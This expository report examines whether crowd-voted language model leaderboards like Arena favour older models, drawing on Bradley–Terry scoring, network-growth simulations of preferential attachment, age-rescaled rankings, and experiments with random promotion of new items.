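# Age bias in crowd-voted language model leaderboards, and whether randomly promoting new models corrects it

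## How a pairwise-vote leaderboard works, and what age bias would mean on it

A pairwise-vote leaderboard ranks language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using votes from members of the public who compare two answers at a time. The largest one, Arena, opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) reported 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on its text leaderboard. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the method, describes Arena as one of the most referenced leaderboards in the field. Leading developers cite it, so mistakes in the ranking have consequences.

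Models join the leaderboard at different times. A model that joined a year ago might have 50,000 votes, while a newcomer has 1,000, the minimum for a public score under Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. A ranking has age bias if an item's listing date, rather than its quality, systematically raises or lowers its rank. Rankings by popularity often favor older items in this way. An older scientific paper or web page has had more time to collect citations or links, which bring it more readers, some of whom add further citations or links. One remedy in the literature is random promotion, which gives randomly chosen items more visibility than their current rank would give them.

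No study seems to have tested this account directly on an arena (any platform of this kind). Whether it holds depends largely on how the site distributes votes among models and how it uses them.

### One battle, from prompt to names

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The user writes the prompt. The site presets none, partly because Chiang and colleagues wanted questions that resemble real use. Two unnamed models answer side by side. The user can keep chatting with both before voting for one of them or pressing "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. It then draws a new pair for the next answer, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

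Chiang and colleagues used keyword filters to remove conversations in which a model revealed its identity by mentioning its own name or its maker's. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote currently counts towards the ranking only if the user cast it while the models were still anonymous. Votes from Arena's side-by-side mode, where users choose the two models themselves, do not count.

The platform, not the voter, picks the two models in each battle. This is very different from citation, where authors choose which papers to cite and can only cite those they have come across, which favours well-known papers. A voter who admires the top-ranked model can't request it, and can only guess from its style whether it is on the screen. Fame among voters therefore cannot directly bring a model more battles. The platform can still give some models more battles than others, and Arena's policy mentions extra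 battles for new and leading models.

In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its direct chats, where a user talks to a model of their own choosing, into battles between two randomly drawn models. The votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboard since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The site still draws the pair, but the user picked the model that produced the earlier part of the conversation, and Arena found that models from the same organisation as that earlier model had an advantage. It added a term to its calculation to correct for this. Without the correction, a company whose models many people already use would probably have gained from that popularity.

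### From votes to a score

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each language model gets one number, its Bradley–Terry score, and the difference between two scores gives the odds that one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

Here a and b are the scores of models A and B. Chiang and colleagues write the same curve with the constant e in place of 10 and without the 400. The published scores are rescaled, with 1,000 added, so that they fall in the range of chess ratings. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls this rescaling "purely cosmetic".

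If A scores 1,500 and B scores 1,400, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so a 100-point lead gives A about a 64% chance of winning. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Gaps at the top of the list are much smaller. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon on Arena by 7 points, which corresponds to about a 51% chance of winning. A score has meaning only relative to the other scores on the list, so adding 50 points to every model would not change any prediction.

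A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The site sorts the models by score, and Arena also shows the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold.

Arena originally used Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess, as described in *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), the post that launched the site. Elo relies on the same curve but updates the scores after each battle. A model's score moves by a constant, K, times the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. With K at 32, a model that wins a battle it had an even chance of winning gains 16 points. Recent battles count more than old ones, which suits a chess player who is improving, and the final score depends on the order of the battles.

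In December 2023 the site switched to Bradley–Terry. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, an update from the research group that then ran the site, explains that the group had the full history of votes and so did not need to update scores after each game. Most models stay the same after release, so the order of their battles should not matter, though the group noted that companies may change the models they host without notice. The new scores were also steadier than the Elo scores, which had varied considerably. The switch bears directly on age because the calculation now treats a vote from a model's first week the same as one from last night.

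### How popular items stay popular

The usual explanation for age bias is preferential attachment, a growth process in which items that already have more links or votes are more likely to receive the next one. Suppose an old web page has 90 links and a new one has 10, and everyone who adds a link chooses between them with probability proportional to their existing links, regardless of quality. After another hundred links, the old page will have 180 on average and the new one 20, doubling the gap between them.

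Citations can behave in much this way. *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) compares the original paper by Barabási and Albert on scale-free networks, in which a few points hold a very large share of the links, with 692 later papers that had the phrase in their titles. By October 2016 the first paper had 11,982 citations. That was 9.78 times what the trend among the later papers would suggest, close to the factor of 9.46 that a simple rich-get-richer model predicts. But this case is favourable to the model, since few fields start so cleanly from a single publication. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008) reports that the advantage varies by field. In some fields it is so strong that an author who wants citations would do better to write the first paper than the best one, while other fields show no such effect.

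Random promotion is meant to interrupt this process. Zhang, Medo and colleagues (2018), in *The long-term impact of ranking algorithms in growing networks*, simulated networks in which new items link to older ones partly by rank. They first corrected the ranking for age by comparing each item with others of about the same age. Then they moved a few randomly chosen items to the top, filling five of the top ten places in their main runs. This would give an overlooked item another chance to attract links.

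An arena could have age bias without any rich-get-richer process. When LMSYS separated the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, the March version scored 49 points higher (1,201 against 1,152), although the site had already stopped entering it in new battles. Users might have liked it better. But LMSYS also considered that the voters and their prompts might have changed over the summer, or that the comparison was unfair because the March version had never been compared with models added after July. Either of those would be age bias. LMSYS put the March version back into battles, and after 1,000 new votes its win rate was holding up. That favours the explanation that users liked it better, though the sample is small.

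### Counts, rates and strengths

How much preferential attachment can distort a list also depends on what the list sorts by. It might sort by a count, such as the number of links or votes an item has received; a rate, such as the share of its battles that a model wins; or a fitted strength, such as the Bradley–Terry score. The order of two models can change with the measure used. In the invented example below, the older model has faced opponents that score 1,400, and the newcomer has faced weaker ones.

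| | Older model | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Battles | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Wins (a count) | 25,000 | 640 |
| Share of battles won (a rate) | 50% | 64% |
| Score of its opponents | 1,400 | 1,300 |
| Fitted strength | 1,400 | 1,400 |

The older model has far more wins but a lower win rate. The two models are equally strong, because a model that beats 1,300-point opponents 64% of the time should be rated 100 points above them, at 1,400. Using win rate removes the advantage of having played more, but a model can still score higher by facing weaker opponents, and opponents on an arena do differ in strength. Chiang and colleagues deliberately paired models of similar strength more often, which pulls win rates towards a half for strong and weak models alike.

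Researchers developed the age-bias account for popularity measured by counts, such as incoming links in Zhang and colleagues' work and citations in the citation studies. A new link or citation can only raise the total, so older items have an advantage because they have had more time to collect them. In a pairwise battle, a vote can also lower a model's score, because one model's win is the other's loss unless they tie. A model that keeps winning as often as its score predicts will keep about the same score, however many votes it collects.

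On Arena's leaderboard, a model with many votes can rank far below one with few. In the table that LMSYS published in December 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 had the most votes, 15,974, but ranked fourth, while GPT-4-Turbo ranked first with 7,007. On 18 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 4,273 votes, while Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from early 2024, had the most votes, 194,909, and ranked 262nd. The site clearly does not sort by vote count, but a subtler age bias could still exist. Claude 3 Opus might rank somewhat higher than it should and yet sit far below models two years younger.

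Preferential attachment would operate on an arena only if both a high rank brought a model more votes and more votes raised its rank. The first condition depends on how the site distributes battles among models, and the second on how it calculates scores.

### What would make a ranking fair

In this report, a ranking is fair if its order matches the quality that voters would find under equal conditions, regardless of when each model joined. Quality here means what voters prefer, which may differ from accuracy or safety. Zhang and colleagues similarly define an item's quality as the success it would have without social influence. Nobody can observe that in most real networks, but an arena gets closer by hiding the models' names from voters.

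Chiang and colleagues define part of "equal conditions" precisely. They aim for the scores that models would get if every pair met equally often, so they give more weight to votes from pairs that the site rarely draws. But weighting by pair cannot correct for changes in users' prompts over time. A model that collected most of its votes in 2024 was judged mostly on that year's prompts, while a newcomer is judged on today's.

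Giving models equal visibility is a different aim from ranking them accurately. Zhang and colleagues use one set of measures for how well popularity and scores follow quality, and another for how evenly popularity is spread. A site that shuffled its list at random every day would give all models the same exposure, but readers couldn't tell from the list which were better. A leaderboard could also rank models correctly even if the older ones had fifty times as many votes as the newcomers.

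A model on an arena has two kinds of visibility. Its place on the public list affects how many people read about it, and its sampling rate, the share of battles in which the platform includes it, determines how fast evidence about it builds up. On the web, a high rank brings a page links, so promoting the page changes both its exposure and its future link total. On an arena, moving a model up the public list would not bring it more votes in blind battles unless the site gave more battles to models near the top. Anyone promoting new models at random would therefore have to decide whether to change their list position or their sampling rate.

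## Network-growth models of age bias and random promotion

Zhang and colleagues tested random promotion in a computer simulation of a growing network. The network's items, called nodes, could be web pages or scientific papers, and the links between them could be hyperlinks or citations. The researchers assigned each node a quality in advance so they could check whether the best nodes ended up with the most links.

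### How the simulated network grows

One new node joins at each step and links to m nodes that are already there. In the main runs m is 6 and growth stops at 10,000 nodes. The program picks the target of each link in one of two ways. With probability β it goes by the ranking, and a node's chance of getting the link depends only on its position, r:

P(node at rank r) = r^(−α) / (1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + n^(−α))

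Here n is the number of nodes so far. With probability 1 − β, the program selects a node by quality instead of ranking, so a node with twice the quality is twice as likely to be selected.

In words, β is how much people rely on the ranking, and α is how reluctant they are to look below the top of it. At β = 0.7 the ranking decides seven links in ten. At α = 0 every position has the same chance, and as α rises the links that follow the ranking crowd towards the top. In a network of 10,000 nodes, the formula gives these shares:

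| α | Top node's share of ranking-led links | Top ten's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 77% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% |

Fortunato, Flammini and Menczer (2006) proposed the ranking rule in *Scale-free network growth by ranking*, reasoning that people often know which of two things is more popular without knowing by how much. A search engine, for example, shows the order of its results but not their scores. They estimated from search-engine logs that clicks fall off with rank at an α of 1.6, which would give the top ten of 10,000 nodes about 82% of the links made by the ranking rule.

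Zhang and colleagues added links based on node quality. Most of their nodes are mediocre and a few are excellent. The minimum quality is 1, the average is 2, and about one node in a hundred exceeds 10. A node's quality does not depend on when it joins.

### Older nodes lead even if nobody follows the ranking

Suppose that β is 0, so that every link goes by quality. The paper's appendix labels this case β = 1, but by the definition in its main text it is β = 0. When the network has t nodes, a node of quality q can expect m × q / (q̄ × t) links from the next arrival, where q̄ is the average quality. Adding this up over all the steps since the i-th node joined gives its expected number of links, k, once the network has N nodes:

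k ≈ m × (q / q̄) × ln((N − 1) / (i − 1))

With N at 10,000 and m at 6, a node of average quality gets about 27.6 links if it is node 101 and about 4.2 if it is node 5,001. To match node 101, node 5,001 would have to be 6.6 times as good as the average, and only about one node in 180 is that good in these simulations.

Node 101 leads because it gained links faster when the network was small. With only a hundred or so possible targets, it gained a link about every 17 steps. By the time node 5,001 joined, both nodes were gaining one about every 830 steps. They gain links equally fast from then on, so the gap stays at about 23 links but shrinks relative to their totals. If the network grew to a million nodes, node 101 would have about 55 links and node 5,001 about 32.

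*Network growth under opportunistic attachment* (2024) describes a similar effect in networks of 100 nodes. When new nodes linked to random targets, early nodes tended to stay higher in the ranking. So a count can have age bias without preferential attachment, because older items have been collecting for longer and started with fewer competitors.

When people do follow a ranking by link count, the lead grows much larger. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to the link counts of nodes from different periods. For nodes of the lowest quality, the fits give these numbers of links:

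| β | Nodes 51 to 550 | Nodes 1,551 to 2,050 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.6 | 14.0 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 19.2 | 2.7 | 7.1 |

At β = 0, the formula above gives a ratio of about 2.1, so the older group would have roughly twice as many links even without reliance on the ranking. Heavy reliance on the ranking raises that to roughly seven times as many.

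Preferential attachment based on the link counts themselves can favor early nodes even more. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* fits such a model to 2,407 papers on network theory. With the fitted values, a paper that appeared 1% of the way into the field should have about 227 citations and one from the halfway point about 4.6, a ratio of 49. Nodes 101 and 5,001, which hold the same relative positions, differ by a factor of 6.6. The actual citations followed the fitted curve well. The first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations, the next tenth 26, and the latest tenth 0.08.

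Papers on adult neural stem cells show a milder pattern. Older papers have more citations, but only in proportion to their age, which suggests that old and new papers attract citations at about the same rate.

### Correcting the count for age

Zhang and colleagues call the number of incoming links a node's indegree, and the version corrected for age its age-rescaled indegree:

R = (k − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the link counts among the hundred or so nodes that joined just before and after the node being scored. An old node with 40 links scores 1 if its group averages 30 links with a standard deviation of 10. A young node with 8 links scores 2 if its group averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2, so it ranks higher despite having a fifth as many links.

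The correction can change a ranking drastically. In the network-theory data, a 2006 paper with 63 citations scored 7.2, slightly above the 7.1 of the most cited paper, which had 2,623 citations. Mariani and Lü (2020), in *Network-based ranking in social systems*, give the example of the February 2016 paper that announced the first direct observation of gravitational waves. At the end of that year, it ranked 12,482nd among the American Physical Society's papers by PageRank, Google's original measure, which gives more credit for links from important nodes. After rescaling, it ranked 16th.

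Dividing by the standard deviation is necessary. *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality* (2016) also tried only dividing each score by the average for its age, but the ranking remained unbalanced because the spread of scores relative to their average varies with age. With the full correction, the paper's measure of imbalance between age groups fell from 117 for PageRank to 1.45. *Unbiased evaluation of ranking metrics reveals consistent performance* (2020) applied the method to citations between papers and between patents, and found that it significantly reduced age bias for almost every combination of dataset and measure.

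In the simulation, the age-rescaled ranking also changed which nodes became popular. At α = 1 and β = 0.7, the correlation between a node's quality and its final number of links was 0.35 when the network grew under the rescaled ranking and 0.12 under the raw counts. The rescaled ranking did better at every setting where the ranking had any influence, and its advantage was largest where people relied on the ranking heavily and rarely looked below the top. Even 0.35 is a modest correlation, since it means quality accounts for about 12% of the variation in links, though quality determines only three links in ten at this setting.

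Much of the harm from ranking by raw counts seems to come from nodes arriving at different times. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, used the same α and β with a fixed set of items that all start with equal popularity. Some reliance on popularity raised the average quality of what people chose, most at α = 1 and a β of about 0.4, although the popularity ranking matched the quality ranking slightly less well. In Zhang and colleagues' growing network, the correlation between popularity and quality falls more or less steadily as α rises, and they attribute the difference to growth.

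Rescaling has a weakness that cannot show up in the simulation. It gives average nodes from different periods the same score, which is right when quality doesn't depend on arrival time. If newer items are better on the whole, as newer language models usually are, rescaling hides that improvement.

### Promoting random nodes to the top

Even after rescaling, a node that gets several early links by chance can pull ahead of equally good nodes of similar age. Random promotion is meant to counter this by giving some of the top places to randomly chosen nodes. It fills five of the top ten places in the main runs, and between half and all of the top ten or top twenty in others. Researchers tested a related idea on real visitors to a joke site, but all the runs here are simulations.

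Zhang and colleagues measure how evenly links are spread by calculating an effective number of nodes. This number would be 100 if 100 nodes shared all the links equally, and 1 if one node had them all. Rescaling raised it compared with raw counts, and random promotion raised it further throughout. A completely random ranking spread links most evenly, with an effective number above 3,000 out of 10,000 nodes.

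With β between 0.7 and 0.9, random promotion made little difference to how well popularity matched quality when α was below 1. When α was above 1, it made the match worse than under the rescaled ranking alone. When β was 0.5 or lower, the results with and without promotion were similar.

The shares in the first table may explain this. At α = 0.5, the top ten places receive 2.5% of the ranking-led links, so promoting a node into one of them does little damage but also gives the node little help. At α = 1.5, the top ten receive 77%. Giving half of those places to random nodes, most of which are mediocre, sends them roughly 38% of the ranking-led links.

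More surprisingly, the correlation between quality and popularity above α = 1 was lower under the rescaled ranking than under a completely random one. Random promotion, which makes the list only partly random, had a lower correlation than both. But this correlation covers all 10,000 nodes, and at high α nearly all links go to a few nodes, so the rest have too few for their quality to show. The rescaled ranking did best at every α when judged by how many of the 100 best nodes were also among the 100 most linked.

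Whether random promotion is a good idea therefore depends on how people use the ranking. If search users behave as Fortunato and colleagues' estimate of 1.6 implies, and mostly link to pages they find near the top, the simulation is evidence against promoting random pages this aggressively, though a gentler version might do better.

Another way to help newcomers is to list the newest items first. *Rank-based attachment leads to power law graphs* (2009) shows mathematically that listing the oldest first produces a few nodes with enormous numbers of links. Its results for the reverse order indicate that this pattern disappears, because no node stays near the top long enough to build a large lead. Like random promotion, newest-first ordering ignores quality, but it gives every newcomer a turn near the top, whereas random promotion in a network of 10,000 nodes will pass over most newcomers at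 any given time.

### Removed nodes and real citations

Web pages disappear and people leave social networks, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which each node has a small chance of being removed at every step. Depending on the removal rate, about 2,000 to 6,300 nodes were still active after 10,000 steps. The rankings compared much as they did without removal. The program removed nodes at random, regardless of age or quality, so a site that deliberately drops old or weak items could get a different result.

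They then tried to match the simulation to citations within two groups of papers from the American Physical Society's journals, one on networks (1,615 papers, 8,222 citations) and one on quantum computation (3,876 papers, 24,213 citations). For each group, they looked for the ranking method and the values of α and β that best reproduced each paper's citation count.

For the network papers, ranking by raw citation count with α and β both at 0.5 gave the best match, but the fit was loose. The simulated count for a paper was off by 3.06 citations on average, while the average paper had 5.1. The researchers then regrew the network under other rankings with the same α and β. Under both the rescaled ranking and the one with random promotion, citations were spread substantially more evenly than they were in the real network. The quantum-computation papers gave similar results.

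This is limited support for the remedy. Nobody has a separate measure of the papers' quality, so Zhang and colleagues used the age-rescaled citation score as a stand-in. Their exercise can therefore suggest that citations would spread more evenly, but it can't show that better papers would get more of them. It also assumes that authors would keep using a ranking the same way after it changed. With α at 0.5, these papers also fall in the range where random promotion has little effect on quality.

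### When younger items win

In 2006 Motwani and Xu analysed a version of preferential attachment in which a page's chance of receiving the next link is proportional to its number of existing links multiplied by its quality. In this model, a younger page eventually overtakes an older one if it is better, but not if the two are equally good.

A better page that joins late can take a long time to catch up with an older one. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) showed in *First to Market is not Everything* that, in the same process, a page's links grow as a power of time, with an exponent proportional to its quality. Suppose the 100th page to join has an exponent of 0.5 and the 1,000th page is 20% better, with an exponent of 0.6. Each starts with one link, and its link count then equals the network's current size divided by its size when the page joined, raised to the page's exponent. The better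 page catches up when the network reaches 100 million pages. If its exponent were 0.8, it would catch up at about 46,000 pages.

Borgs and colleagues also worked out when early pages keep their advantage across the whole network. If all pages are equally good, the earliest tend to have far more links than the rest. If quality varies, better pages gain links faster. If pages close to the best possible quality are rare enough, a constant share of all links keeps moving to new pages that are better than any before them, so preferential attachment alone does not guarantee that the earliest pages keep the most links.

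Age bias can also favour newer nodes. Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2015), in *Ranking nodes in growing networks*, simulated networks in which nodes become less attractive as they age and keep adding links after they join, though less and less often. Old nodes filled the top 1% by both link count and PageRank when nodes stayed attractive for a long time. When attractiveness faded quickly, the ranking by link count had almost no age bias, but PageRank favoured recent nodes.

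PageRank favours recent nodes because it passes credit along links. Old nodes that are still active link to new ones, but new nodes rarely link back to old ones that have lost their appeal, so credit flows from old nodes to new ones and accumulates there.

Scientific papers show the opposite, because a paper's reference list is fixed at publication and can cite only earlier work. In the American Physical Society's citation data, PageRank strongly favoured old papers, and its correlation with estimated paper quality was 0.19, compared with 0.49 for citation counts. On the social network of Digg, a news-sharing site, Mariani and colleagues found that the two measures performed about equally well. The same formula can favour old items in one network and new ones in another, so a ranking's age bias has to be measured in the network where it is used.

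### What the age-bias account assumes

These models differ in their details, but the rich-get-richer explanation of age bias depends on the following conditions. The explanation would apply to an arena only if these conditions also hold for votes.

- People see the ranking, or see items in an order that depends on it. Otherwise β is in effect 0 and a high position brings no extra links. Random promotion relies on the same condition.

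- People choose what to endorse, from a selection that favours popular items. They need not be choosing well. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated a social network whose users reacted to random posts in their feeds. When the feeds showed the most popular posts on the whole site, early reactions predicted later exposure almost perfectly. When the feeds instead showed posts liked by users with similar histories, early reactions did not predict exposure at all. Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, modelled users who can pick out the best item within a random subset. With a little such effort from users and a careful use of popularity, the popularity ranking matched the quality ranking perfectly.

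- Each endorsement adds to the score, as a link or citation does. This condition can produce age bias without the other two, as nodes 101 and 5,001 show: nobody in that example looks at a ranking, and the older node still has over six times as many links.

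## Experiments in which people saw popularity rankings

The growth models assume that items near the top of a popularity ranking attract most of the new links. Data from the early web fit that assumption. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, downloaded 154 websites twice over seven months and counted the links to 7.8 million pages that appeared in both copies. The most-linked 20% of pages gained about 8 million links, more than 70% of the total gained, while the bottom 60% gained almost none.

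The popular pages may have been better, so this difference does not show that rankings caused it. Links also did not grow in strict proportion to existing links, since pages between the 60th and 80th percentiles grew faster, relative to the links they already had, than the pages above them. Cho and Roy could not observe what would change if people stopped using search engines, so they compared two mathematical models. In these models, a new page took about 60 times as long to become popular when people found pages only through a popularity-ranked search engine as when they followed links at random. Separating the effect of a ranking from the quality of the items requires an experiment that controls what people see.

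### The music market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Those in the other eight groups, called worlds, also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the researchers could observe eight separate runs of the same market.

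The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor, so people in the eight worlds saw download counts but no ranking. In the second, they saw the songs in a single column sorted by downloads.

People were more likely to play popular songs when they could see download counts, and the effect was stronger when the songs were sorted by popularity. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that a visitor to one of the worlds in the first experiment had about a 20% chance of playing the most downloaded song and a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. With the sorted list, the chances were almost 50% for the top song and about 5% for one in the middle.

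The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same number of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song has them all. Their measure of unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. For the independent group, they split the visitors into two halves at random and compared those. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, list the results:

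| | Experiment 1 (random order) | Experiment 2 (sorted by downloads) |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality, independent group | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Inequality, average of the eight worlds | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Unpredictability, independent group | 0.5 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| Unpredictability, eight worlds | 0.8 percentage points | 1.3 percentage points |

With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so a typical difference of 1.3 points between worlds is large. In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and it was more unequal in every world with a sorted list than in any world without one. The evidence that sorting also made success less predictable is slightly weaker. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment, but the difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

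Salganik and colleagues used a song's popularity in the independent group as a measure of its quality. Better songs were more popular on average in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could finish at almost any rank.

The experiment shows that a lead that arises by chance can grow when people see it. In a real market, an older item often has such a lead over a newcomer. The experiment does not measure age bias directly, because no song was older than any other.

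### Where popularity has its effect

Visitors to the music site chose which song to play, then whether to download it. Krumme and colleagues built a model in which download counts and screen position affect only the first choice. The model closely reproduced the inequality and unpredictability of both experiments. This suggests, though indirectly, that people judged a song largely on its merits once they had heard it, and that a good song with few downloads suffered mainly because few people played it. Visitors in the independent group, who saw the songs in random order without download counts, were still more likely to play those at the top of the column.

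A third run of the experiment fits this account. Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people, who were older and more international than the first participants, and divided them between an independent group and two worlds with sorted lists. People in these worlds played an average of 7.2 songs, compared with 3.5 in the second experiment. Downloads were about as unequal as before. The worlds seemed to differ less from each other, although there were only two to compare. The researchers suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed.

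Popularity can also affect the votes themselves. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments on a site similar to Reddit one upvote, one downvote or neither. Comments that started with an upvote were more likely to receive further upvotes. Those that started with a downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough extra upvotes that their final scores were no lower than those of comments given neither. Muchnik and colleagues explain this partly by attention, since comments with a starting vote of either kind drew more votes overall.

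### Whether early leads last

The music experiments ended after a few thousand plays per world, so they don't show whether the better songs would eventually have caught up. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), van de Rijt argues that they usually would. A worse option can keep its lead only if the next people choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose that 15% of people would choose option A if they knew nothing about others' choices, but that by chance 95% of the early choosers took it. If later choices fall halfway between people's own preferences and the crowd's, 55% of the next group will choose A. If that group is as large as the first, A's overall share falls to 75%, and only 45% of the group after that will choose it, so A's lead keeps shrinking even though it influences everyone who chooses later.

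Van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier experimental studies and found this pattern in all of them. In one, a follow-up to the music market experiment, the researchers had swapped the download counts of pairs of songs so that the worse song looked more popular. The better songs were still catching up when the experiment ended. In a new experiment with longer runs, the better option eventually took the lead in every trial.

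These results count against the idea that popularity rankings permanently lock in bad choices. But they apply to settings where people can easily consider every option, and van de Rijt sets aside cases in which unpopular options are hard to find. People can look through 48 songs but not thousands of web pages, so a good page at the bottom of the list may never get the few visitors it needs to start recovering.

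### The joke site

Random promotion is meant for long lists of this kind, and Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) tested a version of it in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*. They set up a website of jokes and quotations and advertised it daily for 45 days, attracting 962 volunteers. Participants chose what to read from a main page that listed links to the items, ten at a time, under a note saying that the items appeared in descending order of funniness as rated by users. Each item had its own page with buttons to rate it "funny", "neutral" or "not funny".

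The site randomly assigned each new visitor to one of two groups. Each group had the same 1,000 items, ranked by the number of "funny" votes from its own members. In one group, the site followed this order strictly. In the other, it inserted all the items that nobody in the group had viewed yet, starting at rank 21, in a new random order for each visitor. It did not tell visitors about this.

The researchers wanted the site to resemble the web, where most pages are unremarkable and new ones keep arriving. They chose jokes using ratings from the original joke databases, and added quotations that were not meant to be funny so that most items would score low. Items lasted up to 30 days. When one expired, another of the same quality replaced it, starting with no votes.

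Over the last 15 days, after all the original items were gone, the share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher in the group with promotion.

That gain is large for a change that applied only below the top twenty places. An item's visits fell with its rank according to a power law with an exponent of about 1.5, the same as in logs from the search engine AltaVista. At that rate, the item at rank 21 gets about a hundredth as many visits as the top item, and all items below rank 20 together get only about 15% of visits. Much of the gain therefore probably came from funny items that won their first votes after promotion and then rose into the top twenty under the ordinary ranking rule.

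The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because the experiment had only one group with promotion and one without. In the music market, worlds with identical rules produced noticeably different winners, so some of the 60% could be luck. New items in the group without promotion were also at an extra disadvantage. Ties in votes were frequent on such a small site, and the researchers broke them in favour of older items, so a new item with no votes ranked below every older item with no votes.

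The result seems to conflict with the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, in which random promotion made popularity match quality less well when people concentrated this heavily on the top of the list. But the simulation gave half of the top ten places to random items, many of which people had already had a chance to see. Pandey and colleagues promoted only unseen items, and placed them where a bad one would bother few people. They also compared promotion with a plain popularity ranking, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared it with one already corrected for age.

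### How much to randomise, and where

Pandey and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between exploration, showing new pages to find out how good they are, and exploitation, showing pages already known to be good. In their model, a page's popularity is its quality multiplied by the share of users who have visited it at least once. An excellent page therefore has zero popularity until someone visits it, and a strict popularity ranking cannot distinguish it from a bad unvisited page.

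In an invented example, established pages please 30% of their visitors and new pages please 10% on average, but one new page in fifty pleases 60%. Sending 20 visitors to each of fifty new pages takes 1,000 visits and pleases about 200 fewer people than sending them to established pages. The excellent page then pleases 30 more people per hundred visits than the pages it displaces, so it makes up for that loss after about 670 visits. Promoting new pages is worthwhile if the excellent page lasts long enough and attracts enough people to receive those visits.

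To find a good balance, the researchers simulated a community of 10,000 pages and 1,000 users who together made 1,000 visits a day. They judged each ranking by the average quality of the pages people visited. Their promotion rule fills the list from the top. Each position has a fixed probability of getting a promoted page, and otherwise gets the next most popular page. The rule can also leave the first few positions in order of popularity.

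They advise filling about 10% of positions with promoted pages, starting at rank 1 or 2, and promoting only pages that no monitored user has visited. This worked better than promoting pages regardless of how well known they were, because few positions are available and a page that people have already seen benefits less from promotion. Starting at rank 2 protects searches with one obvious answer, such as a university's home page. Starting further down requires more randomisation, since fewer people look there. The joke site was an extreme case, with unseen items filling every position from rank 21 until they ran out.

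The researchers also recommend varying the positions of promoted pages, so that users do not learn to skip them. In the simulation, promotion stopped helping when the average page received 1,000 visits a day, because users then discovered good pages without it.

### Boosts for new items on large platforms

Later field experiments are much larger, though their platforms did not choose new items purely at random. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied a short-video platform with billions of users over three months. The test version reserved some places in people's recommendations for new and little-watched videos, selected for their similarity to what each viewer had watched before. The system chose videos for viewers using a model that learned from earlier viewers' reactions, rather than having them pick from a public ranking.

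Su and colleagues randomly divided both the videos and the viewers into two groups, and viewers could be shown only their own group's videos. Otherwise a video that became popular through promotion in one group would also have spread to the other, hiding the effect of promotion. They stopped promoting a video once it had received a set number of positive reactions, such as likes, and counted only later reactions.

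With promotion, 119% more videos received over 100 positive reactions within a week. Over three months, about 50% more videos passed each of the thresholds of 10,000, one million and ten million. So the benefit lasted after the extra exposure ended, and it extended to major hits. Some of it came from people making more successful videos when the platform promoted new work, which a test with a fixed set of items could not have measured.

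Pinterest, an image-sharing site, combined promotion with changes to how its system predicts what users will like. According to *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the system relied heavily on past engagement, such as saves and clicks, and so tended to underrate new items and overrate old ones. Pinterest hid random parts of the engagement history while training the model, which made it rely more on content. It also gave items with few views a bonus that shrank as they accumulated views.

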